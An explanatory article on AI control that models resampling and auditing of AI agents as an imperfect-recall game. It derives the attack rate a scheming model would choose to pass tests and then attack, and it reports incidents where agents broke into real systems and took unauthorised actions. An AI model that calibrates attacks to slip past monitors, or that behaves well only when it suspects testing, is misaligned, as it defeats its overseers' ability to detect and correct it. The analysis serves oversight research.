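# Resampling an AI agent's actions, auditing its episodes, and the attack rate a scheming model would choose

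## What resampling and auditing do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file. The software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. Agents can work this way for a long time without a person stepping in. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Single runs in those incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one included nearly 1,900 actions.

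An agent's overseer consists of the people and software that check its actions and can stop it. How well they oversee the agent depends on how much they can tell about it from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this the system's monitorability.

Resampling and auditing are two of the overseer's tools. Resampling means drawing the action again from the same model in the same context. Auditing means closely examining some of the agent's finished tasks. An employer who doubts an accountant can do something like auditing, but can't resample, because the accountant can't be made to repeat a decision from the same starting point without knowing about the earlier attempts.

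### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its payroll records from an old database to a new one. The task is one episode, each action is a step, and T is the number of steps, say 200. Before each proposed action runs, a monitor, usually a second AI model, scores how suspicious it looks. Most proposals score low and run at once.

At step 120 the agent proposes a command that copies the salary table to a second location. The command could be a sensible backup or theft, and its score is above the overseer's threshold. Under resampling, the overseer samples the model's action four more times from exactly the same point before deciding whether to block the command or ask a person to review it. Each action sampled at a step is a draw, and k is the number of draws at that step, so k is 5 at step 120 and 1 at every step that raised no suspicion.

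The overseer now has five proposals to compare. It can run the one that looks safest, or treat the set as evidence about the agent and call in a person. Whichever action runs, the software adds it and its result to the agent's record, and the agent goes on to step 121. The other four proposals stay in the overseer's logs, which the agent never sees.

Auditing begins after the episode ends at step 200. The overseer picks a fraction a of all finished episodes for close examination, so a = 0.05 means one episode in twenty. Auditors have more time than a monitor and can see how the whole episode turned out, but the actions have already run by then. AI companies already review their internal agents' work afterward. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors read transcripts of what agents did and human reviewers look at the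 ones the monitors flag. Auditing episodes at random has the advantage of also covering those where nothing looked wrong.

Both tools depend on an overseer to recognise harm, and real overseers miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. The recognition rate r is the probability that the overseer recognises a harmful draw as harmful. The false alarm rate f is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Even a small f adds up over repeated draws. If f is 0.02 and errors on different draws are independent, a harmless agent sets off at least one alarm in about a tenth of the steps where the overseer takes five draws.

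Outsiders have trouble finding out what r is in practice. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test transcripts containing harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. For example, if a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful cases, a filter passes on 80 percent of those, and reviewers escalate 75 percent of what reaches them, r for the whole chain is only 0.54.

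A single value of r is also a simplification, because some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the AI in its testing model a third option besides complying and defecting, which is to "pretend", or take the action that best serves its own ends without any risk of detection. In this model, a misaligned AI always pretends or defects, and testing does nothing to stop it from pretending.

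### Why each draw is a fresh choice

A language model produces an action one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context, which is all the text available to it, including the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the action is complete. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is generated in the same way, so sampling twice from the same context can produce different reasoning and different actions.

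To resample an action, the overseer restores the context as it stood before the action and runs the model again with new random numbers. The model's weights and the text it reads are unchanged, so the probabilities are too, and the draws are independent given the context. If the software always takes the most likely token instead of sampling at random, the draws are nearly identical and the overseer learns almost nothing from them.

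Resampling can estimate how often a model takes an action, which a single transcript can't show. Anthropic used it in its investigation, re-running models from chosen points in the incident transcripts. One internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. In most of the re-runs it kept attacking, and Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. The model acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of the continuations, each five turns long. That rate barely changed when the investigators edited the evidence to make the setting look more real or more simulated.

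The attack rate p is the same kind of quantity for a single action, namely the probability that any one draw is harmful. The 45 percent for Mythos 5 was an observed frequency, and nothing suggests that the model chose it. Even a low p can matter a great deal over a long episode. If p is 0.01 at each of 200 steps and nobody intervenes, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 87 percent.

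### What the model remembers

The agent's context is its memory of the episode. At step 121, it can read the instructions, the 120 actions that ran, and their results. This record influences what it does next, so p can change between steps. Anthropic tested this influence by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40 percent of the time when it was three turns further back, followed by the model's own continued activity.

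A model's memory of a very long episode has gaps because its context has limited room, and the software eventually compacts it by replacing older material with something shorter. Compaction happened twice in the run of nearly 1,900 actions. Before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems, but just afterwards it did so about 40 percent of the time. For shorter tasks, it is reasonable to treat the context as a complete record.

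The model has no record of its other draws. On the fourth draw at step 120, it reads exactly the text it read on the first, so it does not know that the monitor has become suspicious or that three proposals already exist. At step 121, it sees one command in the record for step 120 and cannot tell whether that command was the first proposal or the fifth. It also cannot see audits, because the overseer chooses which episodes to examine after they end. It will not know next week that auditors caught it this week unless the software gives it notes that persist between tasks.

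### Information sets and absentmindedness

Game theory describes this kind of forgetting with information sets. It represents a decision problem as a tree, in which each node is a point where the agent must act and each branch is an available action. An information set is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. In the payroll example, the five draws at step 120 are five nodes in one information set. Step 121 belongs to a different one because the context has changed.

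*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recall by the agent's own history, meaning the information sets it has passed through and the actions it took there. An information set has perfect recall if every node in it has the same history, so that an agent arriving there could reconstruct its past. Otherwise the agent has imperfect recall and lacks information it held earlier. The agent has imperfect recall across the draws at step 120, because it has not acted at this information set before the first draw but has acted there three times before the fourth.

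They fail it through absentmindedness. An information set exhibits absentmindedness if one of its nodes lies on the path to another, so that the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced this decision. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next, from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

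*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that an agent that always knows how many actions it has taken cannot be absentminded, because the count distinguishes any two nodes on the same path. Our agent can count its executed actions but not its draws, so it has recall along the episode but is absentminded across the draws at a step. Running the five draws in parallel would not change this. Their order in the tree is arbitrary, and Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues observe in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that many running copies of one program can count as a single agent whose copies lack each other's information.

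A behavioural strategy gives each information set a fixed probability for each action, and the agent makes a fresh random choice at every visit. If we sort the possible actions at step 120 into harmful and harmless, the strategy at that step reduces to a single number p, the probability of a harmful action. The agent therefore cannot plan to attack on the first draw and behave if the overseer asks again, or to make exactly one of the five draws harmful, though either plan would suit a dishonest agent. All five draws are harmful if p = 1, and none is if p = 0. For values in between, the number of harmful draws is random. At p = 0.2, all five are harmless about a third of the time, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33.

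An agent with perfect recall and no opponent never needs to randomise, because some definite action is always at least as good, as Tewolde and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. An agent with imperfect recall may have to randomise to do well. If the agent is absentminded, the same probability p of taking an action enters the calculation once for every visit to the decision point, so the expected payoff contains higher powers of p and can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

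Piccione and Rubinstein warned that information sets and strategies need careful interpretation when recall is imperfect. It is hard to say what a forgetful human has forgotten. With a language model, the overseer can check, because the log records what was in the context at each draw. The random choice is also an operation that the software performs. It is much less clear whether a model could steer its own sampling towards a p of its choosing.

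Several authors have used the same idea to study how to test an AI before putting it to work. In one version of the model by Kovařík and colleagues, an AI that keeps no memory between inputs has to pick one probability of defecting, which applies independently to every input, test or real. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) have the overseer impose the forgetting on purpose, so that the AI cannot tell a real task from a simulated one. The overseer also announces its rule for testing and is committed to following it. Such a rule can screen, which means exposing a misaligned AI during the tests, and it can discipline, which means making a misaligned AI behave well more often. Resampling uses this arrangement within the task, where the agent knows that its proposal might run, but not whether the overseer will run this draw or only learn from it.

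### Why assume a scheming model

A scheming model pursues goals its developers would reject and hides this. Scheming is a hypothesis about a model, and one harmful draw does not establish it, because an honest model can also make harmful mistakes. Telling intent from error takes statistics on many draws. The hypothesis does not require the model to be conscious or have real desires. Kovařík and colleagues require only that a system behave as if it were reasoning strategically, as Volkswagen diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode.

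The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic found misaligned acts in its four incidents, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Good behaviour in tests is not conclusive, because models may recognise tests more often than researchers think. Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

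A schemer is still worth assuming because it is the worst case. Suppose the agent gains exactly what the overseer loses. If resampling and audits keep the expected harm tolerable at the agent's best attack rate, they keep it tolerable at every other rate, including that of a model that only makes mistakes. Researchers have also tested such methods with models playing the attacker, but those models follow whatever plan their instructions and abilities suggest, which may not be the best one available. The worst case therefore has to be worked out in theory, by finding which attack rate p the agent would choose and what the overseer can do about it.

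## The best attack rate for an agent that cannot tell its trials apart

The absent-minded driver is the simplest agent of this kind. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, and if he drives past both, he must spend the night at a motel at the end of the road. Getting home is worth 4 to him, the motel 1 and the disastrous area 0. He will not be able to tell the exits apart while driving.

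No fixed rule gets him home. He gets 0 if he plans to exit, because he leaves at the first exit, and 1 if he plans to keep driving, because he ends up at the motel. He does better by tossing a coin at each exit. He then leaves at the first exit half the time and gets home or reaches the motel a quarter of the time each, so his average payoff is 1.25.

A fair coin is not quite the best device. If he exits with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability (1 − p)², so his expected payoff is

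4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(1 + 3p).

The expected payoff is 1 at p = 0, rises to a maximum of 4/3 at p = 1/3, and falls to 0 at p = 1. The best plan the driver can make at the bar is therefore p = 1/3, though he may find reasons to change it once he is on the road. With this plan he gets home only two times in nine, while a driver who could remember whether he had already passed an exit would get home every time and earn 4.

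### Why only a forgetful agent gains from randomising

John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising can be strictly better than every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that it can meet the same information set more than once in one run. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. An agent that is not absent-minded passes through any given information set at most once. If its behaviour everywhere else is held constant, its expected payoff is a weighted average of what each action available at that set would bring, plus a part that does not depend on the choice made there. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action. Repeating this step at every information set turns the random plan into a fixed plan that is at least as good.

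The proof allows for other kinds of forgetting. Even if an agent forgets what it saw or did an hour ago, a fixed plan will do as well as any random one, provided that the agent never faces the same information set twice. The driver does face the same one twice. To get home, he has to act differently at two places that look the same to him, and no fixed rule lets him do that.

Isbell also showed that wherever a decision tree contains absentmindedness, randomising is strictly better for some payoffs. One way to construct such payoffs is to assign 1 to an outcome that requires two different actions at the same information set, and 0 to every other outcome. Every fixed plan then earns 0, while a plan that gives each action some chance earns more on average. With other payoffs, a fixed plan can be best. If the motel were worth 3 to the driver, his best plan would be to drive past both exits.

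The timing of the randomisation also matters. Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar and decides to exit every time if it lands heads and never if it lands tails. He gets 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. A biased coin cannot raise the average above 1, because the toss only selects one of two fixed plans, and the better one yields 1. Game theorists call a random choice among fixed plans a mixed strategy. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can get the same results from a mixed strategy as from a behavioural one, but, as Chen and colleagues note, this equivalence fails under imperfect recall.

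Isbell thought of the forgetful agent as an organisation whose members share its interests and act at different times on its instructions. That picture fits repeated draws from a language model rather well. Head office can toss a coin once and send everyone the result, or it can tell each member to toss their own. Two members in identical situations can act differently only if each tosses their own coin. The single toss is a mixed strategy, and it needs a channel that carries the result to everyone. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their 2026 benchmark because these strategies imply a form of memory, which the agents in question lack.

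### From motorway exits to tests

Kovařík and colleagues' model of testing has the same structure as the driver's problem. An overseer runs an agent through N tests and deploys it only if it attacks in none of them. The agent cannot tell tests from real use, so it attacks at the same rate p in both. In real use, each attack is worth 1 to the agent and each harmless action is worth u < 1. The agent gets 0 if the overseer rejects it.

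The agent's expected payoff for each planned use is

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u].

The first factor is the agent's chance of passing all N tests, and the second is the average value to the agent of one real use. If the overseer plans 10,000 uses, the whole expression is multiplied by 10,000, so the best p doesn't change.

To find the peak, write q for 1 − p, the probability that the agent behaves. The payoff becomes q^N × [1 − (1 − u)q]. Its slope is zero where N × q^(N−1) equals (N + 1)(1 − u) × q^N, which gives q = N/((N + 1)(1 − u)). The best attack rate is therefore

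p = 1 − N/((N + 1)(1 − u)),

or zero if this is negative. The driver is the case with one test and u = 1/4. His first exit is the test, his second is the real use, and the motel is worth a quarter as much as home. The formula gives 1 − (1/2)/(3/4), which is 1/3 as before.

The arithmetic is simplest at u = 0, where the agent neither gains nor loses from harmless work. The best attack rate is then 1/(N + 1), so with one test the agent attacks half the time. Tewolde and colleagues used the one-test case in 2023 as a version of the motorway in which only the second exit has a payoff. Every fixed plan yields 0, while exiting with probability 1/2 yields 1/4 on average. With nine tests the rate falls to 0.1, and the agent passes all nine with probability 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. With 1,000 tests the rate is 1/1,001, and the agent passes about 37 percent of the time. If the overseer then uses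 it 10,000 times without further checks, it attacks about 10 times.

The agent's chance of passing hardly changes between nine tests and 1,000. It falls toward 1/e, about 36.8 percent, but never below it, because the agent attacks less often when there are more tests. Extra tests do little to expose this agent, but they make it less harmful, since doubling the number of tests roughly halves its attack rate in real use.

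An overseer who ignores this response will read too much into a clean record. Kovařík and colleagues contrast the strategic agent with one whose attack rate is fixed at 1 percent. The fixed-rate agent would pass 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would almost rule it out. The strategic agent passes more than a third of the time, so the same record lowers the probability of misalignment only from an assumed 50 percent to about 27 percent. But a fixed-rate agent that did pass would attack about 100 times in 10,000 uses, ten times as often as the strategic one.

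These figures assume that the overseer recognises every attack in a test. If it recognises only a fraction r of them, the agent passes with probability (1 − rp)^N, and at u = 0 its best attack rate rises to 1/(r(N + 1)), up to a maximum of 1. If the overseer misses half the attacks, for example, the agent's best attack rate doubles and its chance of passing stays the same.

Skipping tests at random also helps the agent. In an example from the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, an attack is worth 10 and a harmless action 1. The overseer plans up to two tests. It runs each with probability 4/5 and otherwise puts the agent straight into real use. The agent's best attack rate is about 0.45, compared with 0.26 if both tests always took place. Attacking is much safer because the agent faces no tests a fifth of the time.

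### What forgetting costs the agent

There is another way to reach 1/(N + 1), which also measures how much the agent loses by forgetting. If it could remember, it would behave in all N tests and attack in real use. One action in N + 1 on that path is an attack. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, consider a forgetful agent that copies the frequencies of the path it would like to follow. At every trial, it takes each action with the probability that matches its share of the path. In a problem without outside chance events, the agent then completes the path with a probability that they call the absentmindedness coefficient. For the testing problem this is

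(N/(N + 1))^N × 1/(N + 1).

Copying frequencies is not always the best plan, but it is here when u = 0, because no other path pays anything.

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. In the testing problem, an agent with perfect recall earns 1 per use, so the value of recall is 1 divided by the coefficient. It is 4 with one test, about 26 with nine, and about 2,700 with 1,000. The last figure is so large because the agent without recall attacks about a thousandth as often and also fails the tests nearly two times in three.

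Forgetting can hurt performance far more than this. In another of their examples, an agent must choose left for the first half of its rounds and right for the second half, and its memory resets after every choice. Its best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which succeeds once in 1,024 attempts over ten rounds. The testing agent also faces ten trials when N is 9, but it completes its preferred path about once in 26 attempts because nine of the ten actions are the same. An attacker that needs only one harmful action can therefore cope better with forgetting than one whose plan requires many different actions in order.

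### What harmless work is worth to the agent

The outcome depends heavily on u, which so far has been either zero or a fixed positive number. Suppose an agent that never attacks considers raising p slightly. Per unit of p, it would gain 1 − u in real use but lose N × u through the added risk of failing one of the N tests. The increase therefore benefits the agent only if u is below 1/(N + 1). Otherwise, the agent never attacks. With 99 tests, this happens when harmless work is worth at least a hundredth of an attack.

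When u is below zero, the agent would rather stay out of use than do harmless work. It then needs a fairly high attack rate to make deployment worthwhile, and no number of tests will push its rate below that minimum. At u = −1, for instance, it must attack more than half the time to come out ahead, so each additional test multiplies its chance of passing by roughly a half. With ten tests, its best attack rate is about 0.55, and it passes them all about 0.04 percent of the time.

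The table shows how sharply outcomes divide around zero as the number of tests grows.

| Value of harmless work (u) | Attack rate, 9 tests | Chance of passing, 9 tests | Attack rate, 1,000 tests | Chance of passing, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 55% | 0.08% | 50% | effectively 0 |
| −0.01 | 10.9% | 35% | 1.1% | 0.002% |
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 42% | 0 | 100% |

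With nine tests, a small shift in u makes little difference. With 1,000, testing almost always exposes an agent that slightly dislikes harmless work, while an agent that slightly likes it never attacks and always passes. The 37 percent in the coding-assistant example of Kovařík and colleagues therefore applies only to an agent that is indifferent to harmless work, or very nearly so.

Nobody knows what u would be for a real scheming model. It could be positive if the model's goals partly overlap with its developers', and negative if its ordinary work served goals it opposed. Chen and colleagues also point out that a misaligned agent may behave less well if it expects another agent with similar preferences to replace it. The agent then loses less from being rejected, which has the same effect as a lower u.

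An agent that values harmless work can benefit from forgetting. Berker and colleagues imagine Alice deciding whether to let an investment bot, Bobble, handle her money after a free trial. If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, its best plan is to cooperate throughout, so Alice invests and both gain. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate during the trial and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both of them worse off.

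Real agents do many kinds of work, and an attack is worth more in some than in others. The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues includes problems in which the overseer tests an agent in several scenarios before deploying it. They observe that an agent may refrain from attacking in one scenario because it hopes to attack in another. Suppose an agent handles two equally common kinds of task, the overseer tests it N times on each, and harmless work is worth nothing to the agent. The agent then does best by never attacking on the less valuable kind if an attack there is worth less than N/(N + 1) times as much as an attack on the other. With nine tests of each kind, that threshold is 90 percent. A clean record on low-value tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would handle a payroll database.

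### When to screen and when to discipline

The overseer's payoffs determine whether it should try to keep a misaligned agent out or make use of it. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the overseer gains G from a good action in real use, loses 1 from a bad one, and gets 0 if it deploys nothing. It initially assigns probability π to the agent being misaligned. An aligned agent shares the overseer's payoffs and always acts well. A misaligned agent gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Dividing these payoffs by R gives the agent above with u = −1/R, so a misaligned agent always prefers rejection to harmless work. Chen and colleagues choose this misaligned agent as a worst case.

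The overseer benefits from deploying a misaligned agent only if the agent acts well with a probability above 1/(G + 1). The agent benefits from deployment only if that probability is below R/(R + 1). If R is greater than 1/G, there is a range of probabilities where both benefit. Chen and colleagues call this the case where disciplining is best. If R is 1/G or less, no such range exists and screening is best. The overseer can then do no better than reject every misaligned agent and deploy every aligned one, which is worth (1 − π)G.

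According to their Proposition 1, an overseer that can commit to a number of tests and a rule for deployment can, with enough tests, get as close as it likes to the best result available in either case.

When screening is the best strategy, the overseer should run every available test and deploy the agent only if it passes them all. Adding tests makes any given trial more likely to be a test, so the agent behaves better, but it also gives the agent more chances to fail one. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, and that the chance of a misaligned agent passing falls towards zero as the number of tests grows. If R = 1, G = 1/2 and the odds of misalignment are even, an overseer without tests would lose on average by deploying, so it would deploy nothing and get 0. With ten tests, only 0.04 percent of misaligned agents pass, and the overseer's expected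 payoff rises to almost exactly 0.25, the most that screening can achieve.

When disciplining is best, the overseer deploys any agent that behaves well in a large enough share of its tests, with the cut-off set just below R/(R + 1). Requiring a perfect record would turn away agents that the overseer could profitably use. Over many tests, the share of good actions settles close to the agent's true rate, so an agent that aims below the cut-off will almost certainly fail, and one that aims exactly at it will fail about half the time. The misaligned agent therefore does best by aiming slightly above it. As the number of tests grows, this agent becomes almost sure to pass, and it behaves as well in real use as it can while still gaining anything from deployment.

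Suppose R = 4, G = 1 and the agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned agent is willing to act well up to 80 percent of the time, and the overseer needs it to do so only 50 percent of the time. Perfect screening would earn the overseer 0.5, and perfect disciplining would earn it 0.8. Getting close to 0.8 takes many tests. With 1,000 tests and a cut-off of 75 percent, the misaligned agent's best plan is to act well about 76 percent of the time. It then passes about four times in five, and the overseer earns about 0.71.

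Disciplining of this kind means knowingly using an agent that attacks about a fifth of the time. This makes sense only if an attack does about as much damage as a good action does good. If an attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a good action does good, G is 0.001, and the overseer needs good behaviour more than 99.9 percent of the time. Disciplining is then best only for an agent that values an attack over 1,000 times as much as it dislikes a harmless action. Screening is the more likely goal for an agent with access to valuable systems.

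The model assumes that aligned agents never err and overseers never misjudge a test. Without these assumptions, screening by a perfect record can reject honest agents. With a false alarm rate of 0.001 per test, an honest agent would fail at least one of 1,000 tests about 63 percent of the time. An overseer that tolerates a few alarms would reject fewer honest agents, but would also give a misaligned one room to attack. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a later economics paper on delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, studies how to structure information and discretion to limit the harm a misaligned AI could do, rather than how to detect misalignment through tests.

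### What the overseer loses without commitment

In Proposition 2, the overseer can no longer commit in advance and instead decides whether to deploy after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's.

If screening is best, the overseer loses nothing in the long run. A bad action in any test proves that the agent is misaligned and so not worth deploying. After a perfect record over enough tests, the agent is so likely to be aligned that the overseer is willing to deploy it. The overseer therefore has no reason to break its rule in either case, and screening still becomes perfect as the number of tests grows.

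Disciplining is harder to sustain. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth using, an overseer who was free to choose would deploy it whatever the tests showed. The agent would then have no reason to behave well and would attack every time. In equilibrium, the misaligned agent behaves well with probability 1/(G + 1), which makes the overseer indifferent between deploying it and rejecting it.

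In the example with R = 4 and G = 1, two tests are enough to produce this. The overseer deploys after two good actions, deploys with probability 0.2 if only the second action is bad, and otherwise rejects the agent. The misaligned agent's best response is to act well half the time. The overseer then gains nothing from the misaligned agent on average and earns 0.5 overall, whereas commitment could bring it close to 0.8. Chen and colleagues show that this loss is general, since no equilibrium gives the overseer more than (1 − π)G, the value of perfect screening.

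But if harmless work is worth something to the misaligned agent, the overseer can get perfect behaviour from the agent with a finite number of tests, even without commitment. This matches the threshold above, where an agent with u = 0.01 stops attacking once there are 99 tests.

Commitment matters far more when the agent can remember. The overseer can still keep the agent unsure when the tests will end by drawing the number of tests at random. If the overseer is bound to its draw, this works as well in the long run as if the agent forgot. Suppose every number of tests from zero up to a large maximum is equally likely, and screening is best. The misaligned agent's best plan is then to attack at the first opportunity, which succeeds only if the overseer drew zero.

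Without commitment, the random schedule does not help the overseer. An agent that reaches the trial after the last possible test knows that the trial is real, so a misaligned agent attacks then. The overseer can foresee this, but it cannot tell from a clean record whether the agent is aligned, because a misaligned agent that waits for the end produces the same record as an aligned one. Chen and colleagues prove that an overseer in this position can do no better than ignore the tests and decide based on its initial estimate of π. A forgetful agent cannot wait for the end because it never knows when it has reached it.

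## How an agent could arrive at this rate

An agent that gains nothing from harmless work does best against N tests by attacking at rate 1/(N + 1). It could choose this rate before it starts work, as the driver does at the bar, or it could reason about what to do each time it faces the decision. Training could also push its behaviour towards this rate without the agent working it out.

An agent with perfect recall does equally well whether it plans ahead or reasons as it goes. Its best plan still looks best at every point along the way, and any plan that looks best at every point is a best plan. This equivalence no longer holds when the agent is absentminded.

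### The driver changes his mind

The driver's best plan is to exit with probability 1/3. Suppose he reaches an exit and reviews the plan. He meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three in five of the exits he meets are first exits. He therefore gives probability 0.6 to being at the first one. If he now picks a new exit probability p for this exit and any later one, he expects

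0.6 × (1 − p)(1 + 3p) + 0.4 × (1 + 3p).

This expression peaks at p = 2/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned rate. So the driver now wants to continue with probability 1/3, although at the bar he settled on 2/3. He has learned nothing since then, because he always knew he would reach an exit, and he still wants the same things. If he follows the new rate at every exit, he averages only 1, the same as if he never exited.

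The driver would revise this rate too. If he exits with probability 2/3, he is less likely to reach the second exit, so his belief that he is at the first rises to 0.75 and his preferred exit probability drops to 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the agent never wants to replace it along the way, and the only such strategy here is to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan.

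The same reasoning would make a tested agent more aggressive. When harmless work is worth nothing to it, its time-consistent attack rate is 2/(N + 2), which approaches double the rate under its best plan as N grows. With nine tests, it would attack 18 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and its chance of passing all nine would fall from 39 to 16 percent. This would benefit the overseer, because the chance that the agent passes and then attacks on its first real use would fall from 3.9 to 3.0 percent.

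### Is there really a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the driver weighs different things at the bar and on the road, but denied that this makes him inconsistent. They argued that a driver at one exit can decide only what he does at that exit. He knows he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he can't control what he does there, so he should take his behaviour there as given and ask whether a different action at his current exit would help.

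Under the best plan, the driver has no reason at an exit to abandon the coin he chose at the bar, because exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff. Exiting yields 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first. He has a 0.4 probability of being at the second, so exiting yields 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he continues from the first exit, he gets home a third of the time and otherwise reaches the motel, for an average of 2. Continuing from the second exit yields 1. Continuing therefore averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

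Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper, crediting discussions with Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson. They called it the modified multiself approach and proved that a best plan always passes its test. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) later extended the approach to games with several players. The proof requires the agent's information to divide its decision points into separate sets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found a case where a best plan fails the test because the information does not divide them this way.

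The driver values his trip at 1.33 at the bar but at 1.6 at the first exit, even though his plan is the same. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), explains such shifts. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, which she cannot tell apart. Her chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4 before the trip and 1/3 at an intersection. The probability rises because at an intersection she may already be at the second, whereas before the trip she still has both to pass. She would therefore refuse to pay $30 before the trip for a ticket worth $100 if the car reaches the end, but she would accept the same offer at an intersection. The ticket is a bad buy at the first intersection but a good enough one at the second that buying at every intersection she reaches earns her $5 on average. The shift in value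 gives the driver no reason to change his plan, and *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) likewise concluded that the danger of his reneging is only apparent.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributed the paradox to how Piccione and Rubinstein modelled the problem. He argued that one can and should always model a decision so that no information set contains two points on the same path. His version replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. Each is equally likely to be the one at the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to exit with probability 1/3.

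Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They objected that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, higher than any strategy can achieve in the original problem. They also doubted that anyone on a motorway would think of himself as two such agents. Aumann and his co-authors had dismissed control over the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what process would convince the driver that his change of mind is a one-off, when he will soon face an identical situation. They found the various assumptions reasonable, but saw no argument that any one of them was the only correct one.

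The way resampling works settles part of this dispute. The reasoning in one draw cannot alter the next, so the agent lacks the control over later decisions that the driver's revision assumes. The draws also cannot take different roles, which rules out Gilboa's unequal equilibrium. But Piccione and Rubinstein's reply still applies, because if the agent reasons its way to an attack in one draw, that is good evidence that it will tend to do the same in others.

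An agent could also avoid the argument by working out the best advance plan at every decision and following it. A post on the LessWrong forum, *the absent minded driver*, asks why Aumann and his co-authors didn't recommend this. Their test can accept several strategies when only one is the best plan, and it requires the agent to estimate where it is. Recomputing the plan avoids both problems. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". A language model can't plan before its first draw, as the driver can at the bar, but it could redo the same calculation from the same context at each draw.

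### Beliefs and decisions have to match

The argument about control over the other exit reflects a more general disagreement about how to choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it should expect to happen given that it takes that action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a smaller sum. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. An evidential agent takes only the closed box because agents who do that usually find the million.

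*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a way to narrow this gap. The predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent may suspect that it is the simulated copy. If it is, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. This possibility gives even a causal agent a reason to take one box. An agent that might be in a test has a similar reason to behave well.

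In the driver's problem, the theories differ in what an agent assumes about its other visits to the same information set. A causal agent assumes that those visits follow the old plan even if it acts differently this time. An evidential agent assumes that any change it makes now applies at every visit, including past ones.

The agent also needs a rule for its beliefs, and the two main rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is put to sleep and wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Thirders answer 1/3, because on average one in three wakings follows heads. Halvers answer 1/2, because the coin lands heads in half of all runs of the experiment.

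Tewolde and colleagues generalise both rules in their 2023 paper. Generalised thirding weights each decision point by how often the agent reaches it. Generalised double halving takes each complete path through the tree that reaches the information set and weights it by its probability, regardless of how many times it passes through the set.

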